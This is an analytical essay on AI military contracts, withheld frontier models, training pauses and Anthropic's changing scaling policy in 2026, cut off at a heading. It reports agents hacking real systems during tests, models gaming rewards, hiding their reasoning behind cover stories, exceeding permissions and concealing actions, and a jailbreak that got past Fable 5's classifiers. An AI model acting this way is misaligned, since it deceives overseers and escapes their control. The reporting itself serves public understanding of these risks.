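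The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. It permits these weapons and doesn't require a person to approve each attack. Designers must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and they must test the weapon in realistic conditions. Senior officials have to review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Some defensive systems under human supervision are exempt, and the deputy secretary can waive the reviews when the military need is urgent. A future secretary could rewrite the directive without asking Congress.

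International rules on autonomous weapons have moved slowly. Governments had been discussing the weapons in Geneva for years when the UN General Assembly added another round of talks in New York, Klare explains in *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions* (2024). On November 21, 2026, after 13 years, the governments in Geneva agreed to start drafting rules. They gave experts two years to produce a text but didn't decide whether it would be legally binding, The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. Governments still have to agree on how much human control to require, and because the Geneva forum works by consensus, one government can hold up the result.

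The Pentagon is creating an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring its drone efforts together. According to DefenseScoop's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026), a November 30 memo set October 1, 2027 as the target for starting operations, more than a year before the experts in Geneva have to finish their draft.

### Two uses that Anthropic refused

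Because there is no treaty and the directive is flexible, a supplier's contract can be one of the few firm limits on how a military uses AI. In 2026, Anthropic tried to keep two such limits in its contracts with the Pentagon.

Anthropic was willing to do military work. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. The terms allowed offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence. That fall, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove its remaining restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but refused to allow lethal autonomous warfare or the mass surveillance of Americans, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

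Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't yet reliable enough to fight autonomously, given the harm a mistake might do. This objection was mostly about the current technology and might not apply to a more reliable model. On surveillance, he argued that AI made things possible that lawmakers hadn't foreseen when they wrote existing law.

On February 24, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth met Amodei. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the new terms. Otherwise he would either label the company a "supply chain risk" or use the Defense Production Act, a law for compelling companies to supply the military, to obtain Claude without the restrictions. It was strange to threaten both, because the first implied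 that Claude was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it.

Amodei refused in public on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase them out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. The formal designation followed on March 3. But Under Secretary Emil Michael, who was handling the negotiations, emailed Amodei on March 4 that they were "very close" to a deal.

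OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. It accepted lawful use as the general standard, but said its contract and technical safeguards would prevent domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In a memo to his staff, Amodei called the safeguards "safety theater". Elon Musk's xAI had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's wording a few days earlier. Some OpenAI and Google employees nevertheless filed a court brief supporting Anthropic.

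### The government's case

The Pentagon's basic argument is that elected leaders and the officials they appoint should decide how the country fights, because they answer to the public and a company's executives don't. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which backed the government in court, said that a supplier can't embed itself in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations" (AFPI). Anyone who thinks companies shouldn't decide by themselves how to handle the risks of AI ought to take this argument seriously, even if they prefer Anthropic's position to Hegseth's.

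Officials also said they couldn't rely on Claude. Michael warned that Anthropic might disable or alter the model during a military operation, and that the Pentagon couldn't see inside it. He said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had expected officials to call Anthropic for permission if they needed an exception to the limits. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation.

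Anthropic replied that it had no access to a model once the Pentagon had installed it, so it couldn't see what soldiers typed, change the model's behavior or switch it off. The government offered no evidence to the contrary. Amodei had also told the Pentagon that he didn't object to the operation, and Anthropic had offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it wanted different terms.

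The fear of sabotage looks weak on this evidence, but the worry about reliability is reasonable. A company trains its model to refuse certain requests, and nobody outside the company can be sure what else it will refuse. The government's difficulty is that this applies to every supplier. Its lawyers conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than other AI models that people can't see inside.

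### Two courts disagree

Hegseth had used two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. In March, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked the measures before her, and on August 27 she ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had illegally punished the company for criticizing it, had given it no fair chance to respond, and had no legal basis for the ban on dealing with military contractors. She accepted that the Pentagon could choose any AI supplier it liked.

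In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other designation in April and upheld it by two votes to one on September 25. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users, and that the argument over the military operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed. He held that Hegseth had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on regulating AI.

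The judges disagreed partly because the laws they were applying are worded differently. The law before Lin concerns sabotage or subversion by an "adversary", an odd term for an American company with a top secret clearance. The law before Katsas covers "any person" who might manipulate a product to deny or disrupt its use. But the judges also read the same events differently. Lin saw the government as making an example of a critic, while Katsas saw it as a customer that couldn't get the terms it considered essential.

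In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Leon Panetta, a former defense secretary and CIA director, and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request (Law360, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* shows that the case was still open in mid-November. Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has overturned rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

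Until then, the label upheld by the appeals court keeps Claude out of Pentagon systems and out of contractors' work on them. MeriTalk explained after the April order that Anthropic can still work with other agencies. Some officials had kept talking to the company anyway. By April, the government was discussing how to use Mythos, a new Anthropic model with unusual hacking ability, and news reports said that the National Security Agency had started using it.

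### The effect of one refusal

Anthropic kept its model out of two uses, and it told the court that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars as a result, far more than the $200 million agreement. The final cost may be smaller. The judges who refused to suspend the label in April saw signs that the stand had also won the company customers, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Even so, an executive at another AI company could easily conclude that it is safer not to ask for limits.

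The refusal did less to keep AI out of autonomous weapons, because the Pentagon needed only one willing supplier. As in the unilateralist's curse, one company that goes ahead can undo the restraint of all the others. Each refusal also makes the contract more valuable to the companies that remain.

Anthropic did make the question public, though. Before February 2026, few people outside the defense world knew or cared what an AI company's military contract permitted. Afterward, OpenAI felt it had to explain its own limits, and employees of rival companies took Anthropic's side in court. The publicity might help produce a law that binds every supplier and the Pentagon. Amodei probably didn't expect the refusal alone to achieve more, since he had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon replace Claude.

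## AI models that companies held back

In February 2019, OpenAI published only a small version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared people would use the full version to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released the full model that November, more than two months after two graduate students published their own replica.

Anthropic also held back a model in 2022. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that the company had delayed the first Claude by roughly six months, partly because it wasn't sure it wanted to "kick off a race". OpenAI soon released ChatGPT and started one anyway, and Amodei thinks the delay cost Anthropic real business. Neither GPT-2 nor the first Claude could have done much damage, but by 2026 the companies were holding back models that could break into computer systems by themselves.

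### Nine weeks for Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Without human help, the model could find and exploit flaws in major operating systems and web browsers that the software's makers didn't know about, which made it useful for both defending and attacking computer networks. Anthropic offered it only to selected organizations that maintain important software, and only for cybersecurity, in a program called Project Glasswing. The company's newly rewritten safety policy didn't require these restrictions, according to a footnote in the model's *system card* (a long report on its tests), so Anthropic could have reversed its decision without breaking its own rules.

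Calling a product too dangerous to sell also advertises it, so some suspicion was natural. Epoch AI, a research institute, examined the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. It couldn't tell how much better the model was at finding flaws in practice.

Anthropic never presented the restriction as permanent. Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, quoted the company's April statement that its "eventual goal" was to let users safely deploy models of this class at scale. He thought giving defenders extra time was a reasonable trade-off. On June 9, about nine weeks after that statement, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Glasswing's members got Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some of the safeguards removed.

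The most important safeguards on Fable 5 are *classifiers*, separate AI systems that look for dangerous requests. When a classifier flags a request, an older and weaker model answers it instead. This happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average, but much more often for biologists and chemists, because Anthropic diverted most requests in their fields. Business customers also had to let the company keep their data for 30 days. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal *jailbreak*, a trick that gets past a model's safeguards on a wide range of tasks, and didn't find one. The UK AI Security Institute made some progress toward one in a brief trial.

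### The order of June 12

Three days after the launch, Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. It had received a government order at 5:21 that afternoon, reportedly from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. As Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains, the order was an export control that barred only foreign nationals from using the models, wherever they lived and even if they worked for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality immediately, so it cut off all of them.

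The letter gave no details of the danger. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), officials had learned that researchers at Amazon could get around the safeguards and have Fable 5 point out security flaws in software. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. When Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models, several weaker ones found the same flaws, and every model it tested could write the same code.

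If that is right, the government pulled an unusually well-protected model over something that competing models could already do. But Anthropic was defending its own product, and the government published neither the order nor its reasons. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) suggests that the Commerce Department probably used a 2018 law that lets it tell a company by private letter that an export license is required. The department often sends such letters about chip sales to China, but it had never used one this broadly. Some observers suspected that the order was connected to the Pentagon dispute.

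On June 26, Lutnick let Mythos 5 go back to "certain trusted partners", according to Fortune (2026). The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day, after 19 days. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time, though it also wrongly flagged ordinary programming requests more often. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) noted that it was still unclear how Anthropic had dealt with the worry about foreign nationals.

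OpenAI had a similar but milder experience. Sobhan (2026) also reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that, at the government's request, OpenAI first offered its new GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners.

The June order lends some support to Schmidt's old idea that people would start turning off the computers, because a company turned off a major product almost immediately. But this was an easy case, because Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, so few businesses could have depended on it, and it ran on servers that Anthropic and its partners controlled. A secret letter is a poor way to decide which models are safe. Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a transparent process set out in law.

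### Training pauses and a shelved model

That summer, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic attacked real computer systems during security tests. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August. Anthropic paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks, according to Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026).

Both companies traced the trouble partly to *reinforcement learning*, in which a model learns by trial and error to earn rewards. The model can learn to earn them by cheating or doing something harmful. OpenAI added monitoring that alerts its staff to worrying activity within 30 minutes and automatically pauses the model if they can't resolve the alert in that time. Anthropic built a system to block attempts to escape from a test. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, called the pauses "a good first step" but wanted slowdowns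 that outsiders could predict and verify, instead of "ad hoc decisions".

In September, OpenAI gave up its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, Reuters reported on September 28. The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model was more deceptive and had difficulty keeping to authorized tasks. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the company went without a new flagship for a month or two at most.

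Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview mainly because people might misuse it, whereas OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 because of how the model itself behaved. Bad model behavior is harder to solve by choosing customers carefully, because even a well-intentioned bank wouldn't want an agent that exceeds its instructions.

### Anthropic's six weeks

On November 30, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei used an essay on slowing AI development to announce another delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that the company delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text, so Anthropic was putting off making the model. Some reports got this slightly wrong. *Anthropic announces six-week delay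 for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026), for example, describes a six-week wait before a release. Amodei wanted time to protect the weights from theft and improve the model's alignment, and he said that no incident had prompted the decision.

Anthropic may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. Amodei also disclosed two other delays but didn't say how long they lasted. The company had postponed some launches because its classifiers weren't good enough at catching misuse, and it had limited its own staff's use of one model while it strengthened its monitoring.

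Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The company is also moving more than 100 employees, including senior leaders, from its model-building teams to safety and security work, on top of the dozens who had already moved. Those moves could slow the company down for longer than the delay.

Investors didn't seem to mind the delay. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). The company had just raised $81 billion in the largest stock market debut on record (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*), so it could afford to wait. One morning's share price is weak evidence about the cost of a delay, but the rise should make it a little easier for another chief executive to propose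 one.

A reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether the pause was real, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one group of models and be about to spend its time and computing power on the later stages of their training anyway. Another reader answered that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. That is plausible, but it means relying on a whistleblower instead of the inspectors a treaty would provide.

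### What employees told Axios

Six days before Amodei's announcement, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Scoop* that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest models could be safely released. More than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates said the companies had models far more powerful than the public ones, and that these had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests.

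The sources gave two main reasons. As models improve, they get better at cheating on the tests that earn them rewards during training, and they reveal less of their reasoning. Companies have monitored models partly by having them write out their thinking step by step, but the most advanced models sometimes leave out steps or write a misleading "cover story".

The employees disagreed about what to do. Some thought researchers could fix these problems. Others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Another option was to keep future frontier models inside the companies and give outsiders access only through products for particular fields, such as science or mathematics. Several employees feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety.

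OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said of the third proposal, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The company added that it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage.

Anonymous employees can exaggerate, and two dozen people are a small part of two large companies. The report doesn't identify the models or describe the tests, so readers can't judge how badly control failed. But its main claims fit what the companies have said publicly. Anthropic's alignment lead wrote in September that development was quickly becoming too fast to keep safe, and OpenAI had shelved a model for similar reasons.

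### Withheld but in use

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on February 24, six weeks before the public heard of it and 15 weeks before the release of Fable 5. Before allowing this, the company held a 24-hour alignment review, which it had never done before, because it wanted some assurance that the model wouldn't damage its internal systems.

The model passed the review, and Anthropic later found problems through internal use. The system card describes rare cases in which the company's models did things they clearly weren't allowed to do, and even rarer cases in which they seemed to hide what they had done. Anthropic also discovered late in its testing that it had risked underestimating what the model could do. Internal deployment was a useful trial in this case, but it took place on the computers of a company that was building even more powerful AI.

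A withheld model can still affect the outside world. For example, an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased Claude model to prove the Riemann hypothesis. A withheld model can also help build its successor. Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview didn't speed up its AI research enough to fit two years of progress into one, but it was less confident in that judgment than it had been for any earlier model.

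A company can withhold each new model from the public and keep advancing as fast as before. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), by Charlotte Stix and colleagues, mostly from the safety group Apollo Research, warned that companies might automate their AI research in private and create a self-reinforcing cycle that outsiders couldn't see. A misaligned system might exploit its role in that research, or a small group might gain enormous power without anyone noticing. The paper predates the incidents of 2026, and much of its argument was necessarily speculative. It looks less speculative now that unreleased models have broken into another company's systems during an internal test.

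A model that a company keeps private can still be stolen. Its weights sit on the developer's servers whether or not the developer sells access, and a thief who copied them could remove the safeguards. Anthropic blocks most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters by default, which should make it harder for a thief to copy the weights out and for a misbehaving model to reach other systems.

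Outsiders also can't examine a model they don't know about. The government heard of Amazon's findings within three days of Fable 5's launch, and security researchers could then look for further weaknesses. With an internal model, the company decides who tests it and how much they see. Anthropic has brought in outside evaluators, including the testing organization METR, and given them access similar to an employee's. This is an improvement, but it still depends on the company inviting them.

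Laws are beginning to cover companies' internal use of their own AI models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks from such use. They must also send summaries of their risk assessments to the state, normally every three months. The public has no right to see these summaries, and a company doesn't need the state's permission to start using a model. The European Union's AI Act gives weaker protection. According to its preamble, the duties on general-purpose models should not cover purely internal uses that affect no one's rights and aren't essential to a product or service for others.

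### Should the best models stay inside?

If a company lets only its employees use a model, criminals outside the company can't ask it for help, and rivals can't train their own models on its answers, a practice called *distillation*. Employees are also easier to monitor than hundreds of millions of customers. The company could still use the model to publish proofs or develop medicines, so the public would get some of the benefits.

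It also resembles Bostrom's plan to study a finished superintelligence before fully deploying it. The Axios report is discouraging for that plan because its sources say the existing models are already hard to contain during tests. Researchers might learn a great deal from studying a superintelligence, but they might not be able to contain it.

The plan also gives the company no reason to stop there. A company that can't sell its best model will be tempted to use it for the most profitable task left, which is building a better one. If that model is also too dangerous to sell, the company will face the same temptation again, and outsiders will no longer be able to tell even roughly from its public releases how far it has got.

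Holding back a powerful model also raises a problem of political power. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, lists exclusive access to powerful AI as one factor that could help a small group seize control of a country. Even people who don't suspect today's executives of plotting a coup could object to a few companies having hacking tools or military advice that their own government may not know about.

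Internal-only use makes most sense for a limited time and a specific purpose, such as giving defenders time to repair software. It makes much less sense as a permanent policy for models that nobody can control. The employees who want to stop training such models have the better argument, because a model can escape from an internal test before anyone has considered releasing it.

As a compromise, Anthropic plans to try waiting 14 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Amodei would like a law to require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days. Two weeks is short, but the review of Mythos Preview in February lasted one day.

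### Restraint or postponement

| Decision in 2026 | What stopped | Stated reason | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April | General release | Hacking ability | About 9 weeks, until Fable 5 |
| Fable 5, June | All access | Government order | 19 days |
| Anthropic's unreleased models, summer | Training | Safety incidents | Several weeks |
| OpenAI's models, August | Some training | Safety incident | 2 weeks |
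| GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Release | Alignment tests | Shelved, with a successor in November |
| Anthropic's next model, November | Pretraining | Security and alignment | At least 6 weeks |

All of these were postponements except the shelving of GPT-6.1, and even that model had a replacement within weeks. Delaying Mythos Preview still gave defenders a head start on attackers and gave the public a model with safeguards that hadn't existed in April. A delay that lasts until a condition is met, such as having a classifier that works, is more useful than one that expires after a set time. Its weakness is that the company sets the condition and decides when it has met it.

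The head start also depended on how long rivals took to catch up. At the end of June, 12 weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic said that no other model could match Mythos 5 at finding and exploiting software flaws. If so, nobody undid its restraint during the nine weeks. The limits that officials requested on GPT-5.6 suggest that OpenAI wasn't far behind, though they don't measure the model's ability. Amodei estimates that Chinese models are in most cases no more than 6 to 12 months behind American ones. A six-week delay would use up an eighth to a quarter of that lead, and perhaps half of a three-month lead over another American company.

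Critics think delays of this length are far too short. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, much longer than America's lead over China. He and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to seek an agreement with China. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, credits Anthropic with sometimes doing the right thing to its own disadvantage, but says it also pushes its competitors to race by racing to stay ahead.

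In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei answers that a leading company can raise everyone's standards, because competitors copy practices that attract good employees. The two companies' similar pauses that summer offer some support for this, though both had also just had frightening incidents. He considers a general pause neither feasible nor desirable, but says that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. So far, Anthropic has only had to wait a few weeks at a time.

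## Anthropic's promise to pause and how it changed

Anthropic decided on those delays case by case. In September 2023 it made a more demanding promise, to stop if its models ever became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. It withdrew that promise in February 2026, before ever having to keep it.

No leading laboratory joined the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute's open letter requested in March 2023. Elon Musk, who signed the letter, announced his own AI company that July. Anthropic offered a conditional pause, which would begin only if its own tests gave it a reason to stop.

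### How the 2023 policy worked

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the levels laboratories use for handling dangerous germs. A chess program belonged to Level 1. Claude 2, Anthropic's best model at the time, belonged to Level 2, because such models could give some information about biological weapons, but not reliably enough to be useful. A Level 3 model would substantially raise the risk of a catastrophe through misuse, or show early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without help. Anthropic used "catastrophe" to mean something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It left Level 4 undefined, but promised to write the tests for it before training any Level 3 model.

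Each level required two sets of safeguards. Containment measures had to be ready before Anthropic trained the model. At Level 3, security had to be good enough that criminals would be unlikely to steal the weights and even a government would find stealing them expensive. Deployment measures had to be ready before anyone, including Anthropic's staff, used the model. At Level 3, experts had to test the model for many hours without getting it to help them cause a catastrophe.

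Anthropic planned to test a model after every fourfold increase in *effective compute*, which counts better training methods as well as more computing power, and at least every three months. It wanted the tests to give a warning while the model was still about a sixfold increase short of the danger level. A model that narrowly avoided a warning at one test could then grow fourfold before the next and still be about a 1.5-fold increase short of that level.

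If a test did go off, Anthropic would follow these steps:

1. If the next level's containment measures were ready, it would switch them on and continue training.
2. If they weren't, it would pause training and check whether the test had been too cautious.
3. After a false alarm, it would write better tests and update the policy before continuing.
4. After a genuine alarm, it would not resume until it had defined the next level and put the containment measures in place.
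5. If the model had already reached the next level, it would lock down the weights and consider deleting them.

Anthropic's central promise was to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever safeguards fell behind. It also committed to managing its finances so that it could afford to pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's interest in such policies, called the promise to pause "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy.

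Anthropic could get out of the promise in two ways. Its board of directors could change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of people with no financial stake in Anthropic who choose some of its directors. Anthropic could also loosen its rules in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state racing recklessly toward a global catastrophe, but ordinary competition was not supposed to count. In a footnote on measuring risk, Anthropic wrote that the danger from other companies' models "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to" be dangerous too.

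### The changes before 2026

In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and admitted some small lapses. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests weren't designed to establish the sixfold margin because nobody knew how to measure it with confidence. Anthropic lengthened the testing interval to six months and dropped the fixed margin. Both changes were sensible, because the original rules had been more precise than the science supported.

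The same revision widened an exception written with rogue states in mind to cover ordinary competitors. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. In March 2025, Anthropic also gave up its promise to define each level's tests in advance.

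Anthropic first switched on its Level 3 safeguards in May 2025. It couldn't show that its models needed them, but it could no longer rule that out. That month it also decided that the security standard didn't have to stop theft by sophisticated insiders, reasoning that few employees could steal the weights and that jailbreaks were a more likely route to misuse.

Anthropic had the safeguards ready, so it didn't have to pause. The promise had worked as a deadline, and the company says this led staff to build better classifiers against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. That was a benefit, but it didn't show whether Anthropic would stop training if it missed a deadline.

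### What Anthropic dropped, kept and added

Until February 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) opened by describing itself as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 of the policy (2026) removed that language. It took effect on February 24, the same day Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum and Anthropic's staff began using an early Mythos Preview.

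Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had said it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had passed another threshold, the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Passing it would have obliged Anthropic to make a formal case that it had the dangers of misaligned models under control. The rewrite replaced this threshold with a much higher one. Anthropic had just published a report on the risk that its latest model might sabotage its work, but it no longer had to prove that the risk was acceptable.

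Anthropic also stopped promising security strong enough to keep government hackers from stealing its most capable models. That standard is now in a list of recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It kept its existing Level 3 protections, the officer in charge of the policy, a channel for anonymous complaints and a yearly outside check on whether it follows its procedures.

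The version now in force is 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), from July, which Anthropic still listed as current on December 2.

| | September 2023 | February 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If safeguards aren't ready | Pause training or delay deployment | Delay only in two situations that depend on rivals | Same, but would "strongly consider" pausing in others |
| Safeguards for future models | Commitments, many still unwritten | Mostly recommendations to the industry | Same |
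| Published assessments | Test results where possible | A risk report every 3 to 6 months | Same, with a note of each redaction |
| Outside review of risk reports | No such reports | Only for highly capable models, if the public report omits important information | Also whenever the Trust asks |
| Who can change the policy | The board, after consulting the Trust | Same | Same |

The risk reports are the most useful addition. They cover Anthropic's most worrying internal models as well as its public ones, and Anthropic has to explain in them why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. If it goes ahead largely because rivals' systems would be dangerous anyway, the board and the Trust must both approve the report.

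Anthropic also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments". It has met some of them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that in October the company finished an automated system for finding jailbreaks, nearly three months early. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic aims to publish a proposal on outside evaluators working inside AI companies by December 15, and a framework on the pace of AI development by January 15, or explain why it hasn't. But the company chooses the goals and judges its own progress, which Williams and Freund call "grading its own homework".

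The two remaining promises to delay apply only to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could automate AI research. Anthropic will delay for as long as it believes it clearly leads everyone else. It will also delay if all its serious competitors have strong safeguards and it doesn't. It makes no promise for a close race in which at least one competitor lacks strong safeguards, which is the situation that worries most people.

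Anthropic also decides what "highly capable" means. In July it specified that a model wouldn't qualify just for speeding up AI progress dramatically if something else slowed it enough that the overall pace stayed the same. There is a case for this, because the threshold is meant to catch runaway acceleration. But AI could then be doing a great deal of the company's research before the promise applied.

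### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's main argument is that the danger depends on every developer, so one company can't remove it by stopping. If the careful companies paused, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones could no longer do safety research on the best models. If Anthropic led by two months and paused for a year, the pause would delay the world's most advanced model by at most two months, and a rival would be ahead for the other ten.

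Anthropic (2026) gave three further reasons when it announced the rewrite. Models had approached the thresholds without clearly crossing them, so the evidence for a pause would have been too ambiguous to persuade anyone else. Governments had acted more slowly than the company had hoped. Some of the safeguards might also be impossible for one company to build. The research organization RAND says that the highest level of security for model weights is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

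Williams and Freund describe another problem with the old policy, which is that it discouraged honesty. If Anthropic had declared that a model crossed a high threshold, it could have been forced into a ruinous pause, so it had a strong incentive to find that the model hadn't crossed it. Without that risk, Anthropic can admit more freely that a model is dangerous, but it can also carry on after admitting it.

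Amodei makes a broader defense in his November essay, arguing that the size of the risk depends on how developers train, test and protect their models. Because many companies can build powerful AI, he thinks how they do it matters enormously. He can point to some results, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months of the first one, and Williams and Freund count 11 companies that have followed Anthropic. California, New York and the European Union have since begun requiring developers to publish such plans.

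The argument about rivals has merit, but it applied equally in 2023, when Anthropic already had competitors and made the promise anyway. By 2026 the dangerous models were much closer, so keeping the promise might soon have required a large sacrifice. Any company that thinks it is more responsible than its rivals can also make this argument, and most probably see themselves that way.

### The critics' case

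In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments. Some concluded that no AI company's safety promises are worth anything.

Technically, Anthropic broke no rule, because the policy always allowed the board to amend it. But the company had advertised the pause as a commitment for more than two years. Williams and Freund note that many people took it as binding, despite the exceptions, and that Anthropic didn't correct them. They were less troubled than other critics by the loss of the promise, partly because they had never expected Anthropic to keep it. They decided that admitting the promise wouldn't be kept was better than pretending it would, but they worry that other companies will weaken their own policies without adding anything in return.

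The harshest public criticism came on November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, in the statement that Pinker signed. Its organizer, the Center for AI Safety, cited the February decision as part of the evidence that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company". The center counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. The Next Web reported that the signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the physicist Max Tegmark, and ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster. They could agree that Anthropic's conduct doesn't match its warnings despite disagreeing about what it should do instead. Still, Nolan describes growing criticism from the AI safety community, which Anthropic once considered its closest ally, so the company can't attribute all the criticism to old opponents.

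A company can consistently fear a race and join it if it believes that its presence makes the race safer, so the charge of hypocrisy is too simple. But outsiders can't easily check this belief, and acting on it has so far also made Anthropic rich.

### OpenAI and Google

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its own safety framework that allows it to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It says it would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly announce the adjustment, and check that the change didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

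These are reasonable conditions, but the last one gets easier to meet as the situation gets worse. Once one dangerous system is available to everybody, a second may add little to the total risk. If several companies have such exceptions, a single careless release could give all of them a reason to lower their standards.

Google broke a simpler pledge. In 2018, after thousands of employees protested a Pentagon contract to analyze drone footage, the company published a list of AI uses it would not pursue, including weapons. It removed the list in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and his colleague James Manyika wrote at the time that there was a global competition for AI leadership and that democracies should win it.

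Google couldn't blame an ambiguous test for dropping its weapons pledge, since a company generally knows whether it is building a weapon. That pledge lasted less than seven years, and Anthropic's lasted less than two and a half. Competition is the reason OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have in common, so clearer thresholds alone probably wouldn't have made Anthropic keep its promise.

### What might have made the promise harder to change

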